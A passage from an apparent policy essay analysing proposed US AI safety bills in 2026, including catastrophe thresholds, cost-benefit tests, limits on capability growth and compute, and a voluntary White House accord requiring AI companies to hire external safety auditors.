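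The July bill defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. It set no numerical probability and required only a "foreseeable, material risk". Anthropic's draft bill, as TechSpot described it, has nearly the same figures for when the government may block a model. Yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is today. If Hashim is right, the weakness must be in other provisions, such as those on who has to prove what.

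Verifiers under the July bill would have asked whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test at least takes costs and benefits into account, which EPA is not allowed to do when it sets an air standard. But a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, since the expected damage is only $10 billion. Many people would reject that tradeoff, particularly if the benefits went to the company's customers and the damage fell on everyone. A separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes, set below 1%, would exclude such a model.

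The SAFE AI Act would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing a model. An absolute limit on growth would be hard to enforce. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, so a company and the agency could each pick an analysis that suited them. Growth would work better as a trigger for an inspection. Inputs such as computing power are more suitable for a firm limit because an inspector can check them against a company's records, but that limit would have to come down as algorithms improved.

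Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as built to adapt as the technology changes (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Leaving the numbers to an agency helps with that, but most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent pace, the best models gain about 21 points on Epoch's index in that time, roughly the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Any score Congress wrote into the bill now would probably be out of date before it applied, so the text should name the harms and the acceptable risk and leave out the scores. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, and the Secretary would have to use them on judgment alone until the standards existed.

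### The standards due in January

The White House accord, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, will produce results sooner. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline.

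This leaves each company to write its own standards, which is the arrangement the surveyed experts liked least. The auditors will also arrive a month before the standards are due. That could be useful if the companies let them comment on the drafts. An auditor who sees only the final text can check whether a company followed its standard, but may never learn what stricter versions the company considered.

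Nobody can validate a new measure of danger by the end of January. A company could still write down which test result, on which version of the test, would make it delay a release, who would decide, and which other cutoffs it rejected. If it gave the auditor a dated copy before testing its next model, the auditor could later tell whether the company had changed the standard after seeing the score.
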